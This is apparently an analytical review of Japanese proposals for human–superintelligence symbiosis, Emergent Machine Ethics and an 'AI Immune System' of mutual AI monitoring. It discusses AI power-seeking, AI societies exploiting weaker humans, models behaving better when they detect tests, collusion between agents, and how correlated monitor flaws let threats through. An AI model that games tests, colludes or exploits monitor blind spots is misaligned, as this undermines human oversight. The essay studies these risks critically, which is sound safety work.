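- Employees of AI companies may privately agree but find it hard to say so, because their employers present AI as a tool.
- People may instinctively fear something more intelligent than they are.

Only the barrier about speed is an argument against the manifesto's claim. The others are reasons someone might not sign even if the claim were true. The list came from three people who supported symbiosis, so it may understate how many people found the proposal unconvincing.

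Matsubara tried to reassure people who regard AI as a tool by arguing that something can be both a tool and a partner. When computers began to threaten professional shogi players, some researchers received threats. Now that programs clearly play better than people, professionals use them to study, and the champion Sota Fujii has brought the game a lot of new attention. Shogi is a good answer to the fear that better AI makes human skill worthless. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that cannot be controlled, because a shogi program doesn't compete with Fujii for land or electricity, and he can turn it off.

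When asked what people could offer AIs, Yamakawa replied that biological societies have developed robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could use them as a reference. That gives AIs a reason to study people, but perhaps not a reason to study them forever or to let them run their own lives.

The second dialogue, on 22 July, was mostly about the AI immune system. Participants didn't produce a list of reasons for not signing, but they raised questions that might make a cautious person hesitate. Kazuya Saginawa, who runs the data science company bitgrit, asked how a society of AIs with different beliefs should weigh their opinions and judge what counts as deviant behaviour. Yamakawa answered that disputes about facts should settle as evidence accumulates, while disputes about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. But someone would still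 have to choose those rules, and it is unclear how much influence people would have by then.

### Does coexistence require alignment first?

The main objection to the manifesto, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving either alignment or control. Otherwise, the commenter wrote, the superintelligence will eventually do something that people consider catastrophic.

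Another commenter defended the manifesto, arguing that it implies people should spend more on alignment and control, and that it doesn't require the relationship to be equal. In this commenter's view, symbiosis is also for cases in which control partly fails and the superintelligence is only partly aligned. People might then still avoid the worst outcomes, such as suffering on an enormous scale.

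Partial failure is possible, and even slight concern for people might be enough for a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives roughly one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so a superintelligence that could collect most of the rest would give up very little by sparing the planet. But an AI with no concern for people would have no reason to accept even that small loss, and it might have a use for the Earth before it could build anything in space.

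The objection is right about the most important point, that symbiosis doesn't avoid the alignment problem. An AI that reliably protects human well-being is already aligned in a broad sense, whether its developers trained it that way or it developed those values itself. Symbiosis might still lower the standard that AIs have to meet.

The defence also presents the manifesto as more modest than its wording suggests. The sentence that people sign calls symbiosis the "most promising route" rather than a fallback, and the announcement warns that relying solely on guardrails and alignment could threaten civilisation. So someone could reasonably support research on partial failure and still refuse to sign.

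### What planning for failure might cost

Assuming that people will lose control could also make them try less hard to keep it. Funders might move money away from control research, and governments might decide that limits on AI are pointless.

In the call for papers for the AAAI workshop, Workshop on Post-Singularity Symbiosis' *[CFP] PSS 2025* (2024), Yamakawa argued that PSS matters more the smaller humanity's chance of survival is. In an extreme case, he wrote, the work might raise a 1% chance to 10%, a tenfold improvement. But the benefit also depends on how likely people are to need PSS. Let c be the chance that people keep control and s their chance of surviving if they lose it. If keeping control means survival, which is optimistic, their overall chance is

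P = c + (1 − c)s

If c is 50%, raising s from 1% to 10% increases P from 50.5% to 55%. But if the same work made people complacent and c fell to 45%, P would drop back to 50.5%. If c is only 10%, the same improvement in s increases P from 10.9% to 19%, and c would have to fall to 1% to cancel the gain. PSS is therefore a much better bet for someone who thinks control is unlikely than for someone who thinks it is about as likely as not.

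There is no evidence that PSS has drawn effort away from control. Yamakawa includes alignment and monitoring in his plans, and the field is so small that even a small investment might teach people something new. Other researchers also see a gap. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* (2025) that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path after AGI in which human interests are respected. The worry about diverting effort from control applies more to the manifesto, because a public campaign can influence what voters and officials think is possible.

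### Can people stop development?

People's chances of keeping control depend partly on whether they can slow AI down. In 2024 Yamakawa said that halting development would be difficult but that humanity might manage it. At the first dialogue a year later, he called the arrival of superintelligence unavoidable. NDTV's *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*, an opinion column about the manifesto, likewise observed that fear of falling behind was keeping everyone from halting development.

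Fear of falling behind gives each developer a reason to continue, mainly while its rivals do. That reason would be much weaker if every developer could check that its rivals had stopped. Halting development is therefore a coordination problem, which can be very hard to solve without being impossible.

To stop superintelligence, though, the agreement would have to bind every developer capable of building it for as long as it remained dangerous. A company that paused alone would mostly give its rivals time to catch up.

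Public opinion might make limits on development easier to impose. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition's call for AI that stays controllable and serves people, reports a February 2026 poll in which American voters across the political spectrum rejected rapid, lightly regulated development and wanted humans to remain firmly in control. The poll asked people to choose between opposing statements, so it doesn't show how much they would give up for the outcome they preferred. American voters also can't stop laboratories in other countries.

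Yamakawa's 2024 view that development is hard to halt still looks right, but "unavoidable" is too strong. A long and widely shared slowdown would also help PSS, since its researchers don't yet know how to make a superintelligence benevolent or how to get people safely through the transition.

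## Emergent machine ethics, or norms that AIs form among themselves

Yamakawa doubts that people can control a superintelligence, so he wants to know whether it could become ethical without anyone forcing it to. In December 2025 he and three colleagues, Rafal Rzepka, Taichiro Endo and Ryutaro Ichise, proposed Emergent Machine Ethics (EME), a research framework for studying norms that AIs and humans form through interaction, instead of norms that humans impose. Drivers who meet on a narrow mountain road, for example, usually work out who should reverse, whether or not there is a law about it. The four researchers hope that AIs will arrive at "co-creative ethics", norms that help different kinds of intelligence live together.

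### The case against relying on control

Yamakawa and his colleagues see three limits to human control:

- Supervision doesn't scale. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, but people won't be able to rate the work of a superintelligence.
- Human values change, so an AI with a fixed set of values will fall out of step with the people around it.
- When many advanced AIs interact, the group can behave in ways that nobody intended for any of its members.

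The problems with supervision and with groups are real, but they apply equally to EME. People who can't tell whether a superintelligence's actions are good will struggle to tell whether its ethics are good, and if nobody can predict how a crowd of AIs will behave, nobody can predict which norms it will settle on. The argument about changing values is the weakest of the three, because developers can retrain an AI when values change, as long as they still control it.

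### The three parts of the programme

Ethics Emergence Dynamics (EED) studies how norms arise. Researchers would use game theory and simulations of many learning agents to find out when a society of AIs develops co-creative ethics and when it develops something worse. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) describes EED as value-neutral. One line of work compares life on Earth with AI "life". Both must preserve themselves on limited resources, but an AI can copy itself and may never die. AIs might therefore develop rules that favour the group where humans have rules that protect the individual.

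Yamakawa and his colleagues also suggest that limits on computing power and bandwidth could encourage cooperation, but such limits could also lead to conflict. When energy ran out in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment, some models shared what they had and others attacked.

The Inter-Intelligence Evaluation System (IIES) is a proposed platform on which AIs, humans and hybrids of the two judge each other's conduct. It needs a way to combine many judgements, check which evaluators are reliable and notice when someone breaks a norm. Containing offenders is mainly left to a separate proposal, the AI Immune System. The researchers want the IIES to support AIs that refuse to help make weapons or malware. However, the evaluators judge deviance by their own standards. If 990 of 1,000 evaluators are AIs that consider it normal to mislead people, an AI that tells the truth will get a bad rating.

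Human Co-creation Groundwork (HCG) is where human values come in. It uses familiar techniques:

- imitation learning, in which an AI copies examples of human behaviour
- inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers what people want from what they do
- extensions of Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles

Developers normally use these methods to make an AI behave as they intend, and they retrain it if it doesn't. In HCG, the same training only gives the AI its initial values. People explain the reasons for those values, give the AI more autonomy in stages and discuss its mistakes. The AIs first use these values as criteria for the mutual evaluations, but they may later revise them. Eventually the AIs would also point out ethical inconsistencies in human society.

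Emergent machine ethics (EME) is roughly like bringing up a child, rather than giving an employee a staff handbook. Parents accept that their children will disagree with them about some things, and the children are often right. But parents can usually tell whether a child has thought hard about a question or has been badly influenced by friends. EME doesn't yet have a comparable test for an AI whose values have moved away from the ones people gave it.

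### When cooperation lasts

To find out which norms would survive, the EME researchers want to use a concept from evolutionary game theory. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once nearly everyone follows it, a small number of agents doing something else cannot displace. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an agent playing A against an agent playing B. A strategy S is stable if, for every alternative M, either

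E(S, S) > E(M, S)

or the two are equal and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

In this example with invented payoffs, two agents meet repeatedly, and each time they either cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. After each round, they meet again with probability δ. Both follow the norm of cooperating until the other agent defects, then defecting against it in every later round.

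An agent that keeps to the norm can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). An agent that defects gets 5 once and then p in every later round, where p is what it can still get while the other is punishing it. Cooperation pays if

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − p)

Between equals, p is 1, so a 50% chance of another round is enough. The table shows how the stronger side's incentives change as p rises when the other side is much weaker and can hardly hurt it.

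| Stronger side's payoff per round under punishment (p) | Chance of another round needed for cooperation | Total from cooperating if δ = 0.9 | Total from defecting if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 14 |
| 2.9 | about 0.95 | 30 | 31.1 |
| 4 | Impossible | 30 | 41 |

In the last row, the stronger side does better under punishment than by cooperating, so no relationship, however long, will make it cooperate.

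If AIs were evenly matched with each other but far stronger than people, they might keep their agreements with each other, because they would lose by breaking them, and break their agreements with people, because they would gain by it. Their society could be peaceful, stable and even rather honourable among its members. Companies in a price-fixing cartel similarly cooperate and punish any member that undercuts the others, while customers pay higher prices. So even if EED found the conditions under which AIs reliably cooperate, their norms wouldn't necessarily protect humans.

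Permanent punishment doesn't fully meet the strict definition of stability either. In a population where everyone follows the norm, an agent that always cooperates and never punishes does just as well, so such agents could become common by chance. With δ = 0.9 and p = 1, a defector starts to do better than everyone else once agents that never punish make up about 44% of the population. A norm can therefore look secure for a long time while fewer and fewer agents would enforce it.

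### An agent that keeps its options open

How large p is depends on how much power an AI has, which is where the theorem about empowerment comes in. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI will try to get more power. They define empowerment by how much an agent's choices can affect what happens next:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

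A is a sequence of actions, S is the situation that results, and I is their mutual information, or how much one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. For example, if a robot has to leave a room through one of four doors, each leading somewhere different, its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If someone locks two of the doors, its empowerment drops to 1 bit, and if only one door is left, it drops to 0.

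The idealised agent in the theorem is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. It considers every environment that a computer could simulate, weighs each by how well it fits the evidence, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching every possible plan.

Computing empowerment exactly is usually too hard, so researchers use an estimate called variational empowerment. Hayashi and Takahashi rewrite it as

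variational empowerment = I(A; S) − D

where D measures the gap between Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions and what the best possible agent would do. As Self-AIXI learns, D shrinks towards zero and variational empowerment rises. They conclude that a universal AI maximises it.

This is a neat connection, but it shows less than the title suggests. When D reaches zero, the estimate of empowerment matches the true value, but the true value hasn't changed. A robot with only one unlocked door can bring D to zero and still have 0 bits of empowerment, and nothing in the equation makes it unlock another. The convergence result, which comes from earlier work by Elliot Catt and colleagues, concerns reward. Two agents can earn the same reward by acting differently, so equal rewards don't guarantee that D reaches zero.

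To conclude that the agent will seek power, they must also argue that getting high rewards often requires an agent to reach situations where it has more control. This is plausible but close to the usual argument for instrumental convergence. Their more original suggestion is that an AI might also seek power out of curiosity. Suppose two regions offer the same immediate reward, but one gives the agent more to do and learn. An agent that only counts immediate reward would be indifferent between them, while one with a drive towards empowerment would choose the region with more options. They warn that even an AI scientist that only wants to discover the truth could behave this way.

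They present no experiments, and they assume unlimited computing power and an agent whose hypotheses include the true environment. They also say designers can adjust the weight on empowerment so that ordinary rewards eventually dominate, which suggests that the drive is at least partly a design choice. Still, if they are right about curious agents, the game gets worse over time. An AI that keeps expanding its options will become harder for people to punish, so p will rise from 1 towards 4 even if the AI never intends any harm.

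### How AIs might come to agree

Hayashi takes a more hopeful view of how AIs might understand each other. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he presented collective predictive coding at a public dialogue in July 2025. This theory, from Tadahiro Taniguchi, describes how agents with different experiences and internal structures can form shared concepts by communicating. Taniguchi also worked on the SERKET robots, in which the modules of one robot exchange probabilities much as separate agents exchange words in collective predictive coding.

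A simple version is a naming game. Two agents see the same object, and one proposes a word for it. The listener compares how well the new word and its current word fit its own experience. It switches if the new word fits better, and sometimes even if it fits worse, with a probability equal to the new word's fit divided by the current word's. If the listener gives the new word a probability of 0.2 and its current word 0.5, it switches 40% of the time. The agents take turns proposing words, and after many rounds their words reflect both agents' evidence, even though neither can observe the other's internal state.

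Hayashi also described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions talked to each other and tended to neutralise each other's views. This might prevent conflict, but it is a poor way to find the truth if one of them was right. He acknowledged that language can also implant false beliefs, and suggested that people might one day have to influence AIs through language, in something like an election campaign, if they can't physically shut them down. But a superintelligence would presumably be better at this than people are.

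The theory explains agreement about facts better than agreement about ethics. A word for a cup has to fit the cup, which constrains both agents, but a norm about who gets the electricity only has to suit whoever is taking part in the conversation.

### What language-model agents have done so far

Norms emerge among language-model agents. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) discusses an experiment in which each agent wrote its own strategy as a single sentence. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those running GPT-4o, while groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash often collapsed. These models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the finding that results varied between models and even between runs of the same model.

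*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), which was partly funded by a Japanese government agency, also found systematic differences between models. It warns that the choice of model can bias the norms of a whole society of agents, and calls for safeguards to keep harmful norms from spreading. This evidence supports one part of EME, since it suggests that an AI's initial values affect the norms its group forms. It gives less support to the hope that interaction will produce good norms whatever the starting point.

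Agents can also learn to enforce norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which agents developed metanorms just by talking. A metanorm is a rule for punishing those who fail to punish offenders. If AIs already had a norm against mistreating humans, a metanorm could help people who are too weak to defend themselves, because an AI that ignored another AI's mistreatment of humans would be punished too.

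The evidence is mixed on whether AIs would form ethical norms among themselves. In *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that selfish agents did badly and tended to purge themselves, a result that held across several language models. But in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann (2025) tested agents in dilemmas where the moral choice left them worse off, and found that no model was consistently moral. A society that removes its selfish members can also treat outsiders badly, as cartels do.

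*In Search of Machine Normativity* explains a limitation of all these experiments. The experimenter usually decides what the agents want and how the game rewards them, so the payoffs largely determine the outcome. The results show that language models can sustain norms, but not which concerns the models would bring to the game themselves. A better test might have an agent buy supplies for a company, and tell it to get a good deal and to be helpful to the supplier's agent, without scoring it on either goal.

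### A disagreement in Hokkaido

The Japanese AGI research community had discussed EME before the framework appeared. On 1 August 2025, the AGI special interest group that Yamakawa helped found held a panel on the subject at Hokkaido University. Yamakawa wrote the group's published report from the recordings (SIG-AGI, 2025).

The sharpest disagreement was about where an AI's motives should come from. Naoto Iwahashi of Okayama Prefectural University thought it was very risky to let AIs create their own motives. He wanted humans to design them carefully, including one to prevent a human catastrophe. Yamakawa replied that such motives might arise naturally through instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence wouldn't give an AI a reason to stop a pandemic once it no longer needed people. Iwahashi had the stronger argument, at least for as long as people can still design an AI's motives.

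Endo is trying an approach in between. He uses theories of adult psychological development to assess how mature a language model's moral reasoning is, and tries to improve it by having the model reflect on dilemmas. In one classic dilemma, a man steals medicine to save his dying wife because he can't afford it. Yamakawa pointed out that the case would look different if the wife were an AI, because she could be paused and restarted later. Endo said his models had made progress but hadn't reached the stage he was aiming for, which emphasises diversity and the good of the whole.

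Yamakawa also expected an AI society to limit the number of AIs with final authority to between 10 and 100, because each additional one increases the risk of runaway behaviour or a conspiracy. If each AI had an independent 1% chance per year of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one did in a given year would be about 10% with ten AIs and 63% with a hundred. But in Inoue's classification, rule by a few competing AIs usually turns into oligarchy, in which they govern for their own benefit.

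Yamakawa thought it quite conceivable that AIs would form something like a swarm of bees, which protects the colony and cares little about any one member. He also thought AIs might reproduce as jellyfish do, in large numbers with only the successful ones surviving, and called that strategy the complete opposite of leaving no one behind. He hoped that intelligent AIs would value diversity and therefore want to keep humans around, but admitted it was unclear how far they would go. Preserving diversity doesn't require much, since even zoos do it.

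The panel took some comfort from the slow progress of AI agents, which Yamakawa thought gave people valuable time to prepare. Iwahashi thought AI was unlikely to pose a serious threat for at least the next few decades. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so there is probably less time than either of them assumed.

### The workshop in Singapore

EME reached an international audience on 27 January 2026, at a workshop during the AAAI conference in Singapore. The workshop's organisers wanted to combine EME with formal methods, in which researchers write ethical requirements in logic and verify that a program meets them. The September call for papers, *AAAI Machine Ethics Workshop First CFP* (Slavkovik, 2025), invited work on topics such as "emergent cooperation without external enforcement" and ways to measure emergent ethics.

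Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues, in *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, report that the organisers accepted 11 of 23 submitted papers, nine long and two short. One team didn't attend, so ten papers were presented, including Inoue's on forms of government. Much of the work was conceptual. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, criticised fixed rules in reinforcement learning and argued for training virtues instead. Kanwal (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, proposed a formal theory of moral reasoning with limited resources, in which alignment depends more on how much capacity an AI devotes to moral reasoning than on how well it imitates human judgements.

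The two invited speakers viewed emergence differently. Mizuki Oka of the Artificial Life Institute used collective predictive coding to argue for "organic alignment", in which humans and AIs create shared meanings. Elizaveta Tennant, a doctoral student at University College London who also worked at Google DeepMind, was more cautious. In the abstract of her talk, *Between Rules and Reasoning* (2026), she asked whether an AI that learns ethics only mimics moral behaviour "without understanding the stakes". She proposed combining learning with formal rules that people can verify.

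An experiment from the same period shows what can go wrong when an AI learns its first values from people. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a tiny neural network with 104,000 parameters on more than 3 million scenarios from the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public whom a self-driving car should save. The network predicted people's choices in new scenarios with 77% accuracy.

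They then generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and measured how adding each type of character to a group changed the probability that the network would choose to save that group. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 12 percentage points and a girl by 9. A criminal lowered it by 10, an old woman by 6, a cat by 5 and a homeless person by 4.

The 77% figure is hard to interpret because Goel and colleagues don't report how well a program would do by always choosing the same side. In a later test that used the network's own scoring as the right answer, always choosing the same side would have been correct 78% of the time. The biases matter more for EME, because if people's prejudices are among an AI's starting values, and AIs then use those values to judge each other, the prejudices could become part of the norm. More hopefully, the network was small enough for the team to trace the bias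 against criminals to its first layer, where a developer might be able to correct it.

### What if the norms are bad?

The central objection to EME is that emergent norms can be terrible. Human societies have produced slavery, foot-binding and blood feuds through interaction. Some of these lasted for centuries because anyone who refused to take part suffered for it, so a norm's stability is no evidence that it is good. EED could describe accurately which norms will survive, but because it is value-neutral, it can't establish which norms are desirable.

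Yamakawa and his colleagues acknowledge this. They write that they hope for convergence on co-creative ethics but can't guarantee it, and that people have to work to make it happen. EED is supposed to find out what makes good outcomes more likely and how to reduce the risk of bad ones. They also admit that the framework is still theoretical, and that they don't know whether real cooperation is possible with a superintelligence far more powerful than people.

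This is an honest answer, and it makes EME reasonable to study. If AI societies usually exploit whoever is weakest, it would be very useful to learn that before building one. But the four researchers consider human control infeasible once superintelligence arrives, and they describe the groundwork as a foundation that people lay without controlling what the AIs build on it. So if the AIs settled on bad norms, people could do little except try to persuade them to change. The workshop report more cautiously presents EME as a complement to formal methods, which would at least let people fix a few rules in advance, such as a ban on killing, and leave the rest to develop.

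EME could also make the objection easier to test. Nearly all the experiments so far test whether agents cooperate with each other. To test the case that matters most to people, an experiment could add a group that can't retaliate, reward the agents for exploiting it, and see whether they develop a norm against doing so. Researchers could then vary the starting values, the balance of power and the payoffs to find out when the norm fails to protect the group. The results would only be evidence about today's models.

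## The AI Immune System, in which AIs watch one another

Yamakawa's plans leave much of the enforcement of norms to the AI Immune System (AIS), a proposed infrastructure in which AIs monitor one another and contain those that behave dangerously. In July 2025 he presented it as the first layer of a six-layer platform for cooperation between humans and AIs. ALIGN's Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter has since developed the design, which would also apply to people who try to use AI to cause a catastrophe.

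The name comes from the human immune system, which can fight a virus it has never encountered and usually responds faster the second time. The chapter proposes an AI society that does the same with unfamiliar kinds of dangerous behaviour.

### Two failures of human oversight

*Why We Need an AI Immune System Now*, from the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, bases its argument on two claimed failures. One is "pursuit failure", which means that people respond too slowly. According to the Chapter, an error can spread through 50 or more connected systems in tens of seconds, while people notice it after ten minutes and can act only after thirty. It gives no source for these figures, but it does give the real example of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, and attacks and reputation manipulation spread faster than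 the operators could follow.

"Imposed failure" means that standards set by humans stop working. The chapter lists benchmarks on which AI systems have reached the top of the scale, and adds that models may have memorised test questions and can often distinguish tests from real use. It also cites a review of 210 AI safety benchmarks, which concluded that 79% lack probabilistic rigour. The chapter takes this as evidence that human values and judgements can no longer serve as a reliable external standard for AI.

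The argument about speed is convincing, but it only supports automation. Banks already use software to block suspicious card payments within moments, under rules that people choose. The argument about standards is much weaker. If every model gets full marks in an arithmetic test, the test is too easy to rank them, but arithmetic is still a sound standard. One of the chapter's examples looks like a success, because people had defined a danger level and an assessment showed that a model had reached it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model to get a "High" rating for cyber capability.

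Cheating on tests is a more serious problem, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the standard. A model that behaves better when it detects a human's test could do the same with an AI monitor. The chapter nevertheless proposes that the standards develop among the AIs themselves, through emergent machine ethics, while AIS does the tracking and enforcement.

### One anomaly, four layers

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes four layers of defence. Suppose a delivery company's AI purchasing agent starts launching copies of itself on rented computers.

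1. Edge sensors, which watch agents' activity logs and use of resources, notice the jump in computing power.
2. A local guardian combines the signals from several sensors and acts immediately, for example by isolating the program or limiting its resources.
3. If copies turn up at other companies too, the case goes to a regional hub, where many monitoring computers decide together what to do.
4. The global nervous net compares the incident with others around the world and updates the policies that the lower layers follow.

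Six technologies would make this work.

| Technology | Role | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mutual Surveillance Protocol | Lets agents monitor each other and report anomalies | 1 |
| Dynamic Lineage Proof | Tracks where an AI's code came from and how it has changed | 1–2 |
| Behavioral Embedding Anomaly Detection (BEAD) | Represents behaviour as lists of numbers and flags unusual patterns | 1–2 |
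| Lightning BFT | Brings thousands of monitoring computers to agreement in 1–3 seconds, even if some are compromised | 3 |
| Smart Treaty Hooks | Turn international agreements into code that flags violations | 3–4 |
| Hierarchical Automated Decision System (HADS) | Moves from dialogue to restriction, isolation and finally human judgement as the threat grows | 1–4 |

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter also wants a civil registry for AI agents that records each one's identity and whether it has been trustworthy. A small part of this exists. According to the chapter's report on the July 2025 dialogue, Saginawa said that bitgrit issues digital credentials certifying that nobody has tampered with an AI's content or authorship, and combines them with human audits.

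The whole response is designed to take 15–30 seconds, but the chapter reports no measurement to support this target. Lightning BFT is supposed to take 1–3 seconds. BFT stands for Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability of a group of computers to agree even if some send false messages. Standard versions work only if fewer than a third of the computers are faulty. The FLP theorem that Takahashi used also applies here, so the computers might usually agree within two seconds, but the design can't guarantee it.

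HADS leaves the most serious cases to human judgement. But people need about half an hour to act, by the chapter's own figures, so they can't be part of a 15–30 second response. The system could isolate an agent first and ask a person afterwards. That would be fine for the purchasing agent, but not for one that controls a hospital's power supply.

### The plan to 2035

The chapter's roadmap reduces the human role in three stages. In 2026–2027, software detects problems and recommends responses, but people make the decisions. From 2027 to 2032, the system handles known threats by itself and people help with new ones. From 2032 to 2035, it runs almost entirely on its own, and it also monitors for ethical deviations and for catastrophic actions by humans as well as AIs.

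The chapter's plan is to establish trust in each stage before moving to the next. That is sensible, but the roadmap gives dates for the stages without specifying how accurate the system must be to advance. It also doesn't explain how people could take back control of decisions if the system performed badly in, say, 2034. By then other systems might depend on it too heavily for anyone to switch it off, as Takahashi expects of AI ecosystems generally.

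Coverage is another difficulty, because the plan needs sensors in many organisations, regional hubs in politically diverse countries and treaties that governments are willing to turn into code. A developer who refused to install the sensors would be largely outside the system. Speakers at the 2025 dialogue raised part of this problem when they asked how anyone could monitor opaque AI systems from abroad.

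### The Detection Challenge

The first practical test was a public competition on the outermost layer, the edge sensors. In the original plan, participants would read conversations between AI agents that assess insurance claims, and find the ones in which the agents were colluding. The plan had three stages: open agreements to cheat, disguised agreements and an optional stage on cartels of several agents.

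The competition ran from 1 April to 31 May 2026. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's announcement, *AI Immune System* (2026), describes a simpler task, in which an entrant's program labels each conversation harmful or harmless. Yamakawa organised the competition with Kentaro Inui, a language-processing researcher at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and bitgrit hosted it, with prizes totalling $3,000. Under bitgrit's rules, entrants could build on open models but couldn't use commercial ones, and their programs had to run on a single modest graphics card. These limits suit edge sensors, which have to be cheap enough to run everywhere.

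The design's best feature is that some of the harmless conversations also involve coordination. Two insurance agents that share information to pay an honest claim faster are cooperating, and a detector that flags all cooperation would be useless. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists telling harmful coordination from harmless coordination among the field's open problems. Another is attribution, which means working out which agents are responsible for coordination that emerges from a group. The competition doesn't test attribution, because a program only has to label the conversation as a whole.

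bitgrit planned to announce the winners on 30 June 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December. Even excellent results would cover only a small part of AIS. Entrants labelled finished conversations, so they didn't have to contain an agent, work in real time or cope with opponents who adapt. People also defined what counted as harmful. Outsiders would struggle to check the results, since entrants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement and delete the data afterwards.

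### False alarms and shared blind spots

The chapter publishes no error rates, so the numbers in this part are only illustrations. Suppose AIS checks a million agents once a minute and raises one false alarm per million checks, which would be remarkably accurate:

1,000,000 agents × 1,440 minutes per day ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,440 false alarms a day

If ten agents a day were dangerous and the system caught them all, more than 99% of its alarms would still be false. Checking once a minute is also too slow for a response within 15–30 seconds. Checking every ten seconds at the same error rate would produce 8,640 false alarms a day. If a person needed ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 180 eight-hour shifts a day. A worldwide system may be able to staff that, but the workload creates strong pressure to let the software decide.

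A program that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations might do very well in the Detection Challenge. With a million agents each checked once a minute, the same error rate would mean 14.4 million false alarms a day.

The chapter's main defence against missed threats is redundancy. It argues that an AI might deceive one monitor, but that deceiving all of them at once becomes exponentially harder as their number grows. This is correct if the monitors fail independently. If each of ten monitors misses 10% of dangerous cases, all ten miss the same case with a probability of

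0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

Now suppose that the monitors share a flaw that blinds all of them in 5% of cases. If s is the share of cases affected by the flaw and m is each monitor's miss rate in the remaining cases, the chance that all n monitors miss a case is

P = s + (1 − s)mⁿ

P can't fall below s, however many monitors there are. In the table, m is about 5.3%, so that a single monitor still misses 10% of cases overall.

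| Number of monitors | Chance that all miss, if independent | Chance that all miss, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | Just over 5% |

With the shared flaw, the third monitor adds little and the next seven add almost nothing. Shared flaws are quite likely, because many AI agents run on the same few models and even competing models learn from much of the same text. Different models and detection methods would probably help more than extra copies of the same monitor.

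These calculations also assume that one alarm is enough to trigger a response. In that case, ten monitors that make independent mistakes raise about ten times as many false alarms as one. The regional hubs are supposed to decide collectively, which would filter out most false alarms but let more threats through. If at least six of ten independent monitors must agree, the chance of missing a dangerous case rises from 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 600.

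### What Yampolskiy's arguments rule out

The chapter relies heavily on Yampolskiy, an early signatory of Yamakawa's manifesto. It cites his "impossibility theorems" to show that people can't control advanced AI through external standards. It then argues that the theorems assume a human monitor, so using AI monitors fundamentally changes the problem.

"Theorems" is too strong a word for the arguments in *On monitorability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2024). According to *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy, an impossibility theorem demonstrates that a particular problem can't be solved as described. The 2024 paper gives a long list of reasons why accurate monitoring is, in Yampolskiy's words, "likely to be impossible", ranging from slow human reactions to the privacy of conscious experience. A few draw on mathematical proofs by other researchers, but most are informal.

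The reply has a more basic problem, because Yampolskiy writes that his conclusion holds "even if an AI Monitor is not human". AI monitors would remove the arguments about human reaction times and lifespans, but his argument that some abilities can't be predicted before they emerge applies to any monitor. He also thinks that more advanced agents can monitor less advanced ones but not the other way round. The chapter proposes giving the monitors a lasting advantage in resources. It is unclear how they would get one, since the companies with the most computing power are likely to be the ones building the AIs that most need monitoring.

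The chapter has a better reply, which is that AIS relies mainly on detecting unusual behaviour once it has started, not on prediction. A smoke alarm is useful even though it can't predict fires. Yampolskiy defines monitorability as the ability to predict an AI's advanced capabilities accurately before they appear, so his arguments don't rule out detecting behaviour after it starts. He also lists AIs that monitor each other as one way to reduce the risk, though not as a solution.

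Detection still fails if the harm is done before the alarm goes off, or if the dangerous behaviour looks normal. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The better reply also weakens the chapter's case for letting AIs set the standards. If monitors can detect dangerous behaviour without predicting or fully understanding an AI, they can follow rules that people wrote. AI monitors would solve the problem of speed, and people could keep the final say over what counts as dangerous.

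### Who watches the watchers?

In AIS, the agents that monitor others are also monitored. This is intended to avoid relying on a single supervisor more intelligent than everything it supervises. Yampolskiy warns that such a supervisor could become uncontrollable or manipulate the AIs it monitors, and that monitors and monitored AIs could enter an arms race.

Mutual monitoring spreads the risk but doesn't remove it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that monitoring agents are vulnerable to the same problems as other agents, and that their failures could do lasting damage because people will have come to trust them. AIS also has a top layer, the global nervous net. Whoever controls it, whether a government, a company or a group of AIs, can change what all the other layers classify as dangerous.

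*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment. The researchers rebuilt Emergence World, a simulated town where language-model agents talk, work and make laws but can also steal, attack each other and burn down buildings. They ran all the agents on Grok because the Grok version of the original town had been the most violent. Over 79 runs, they compared several ways of enforcing rules.

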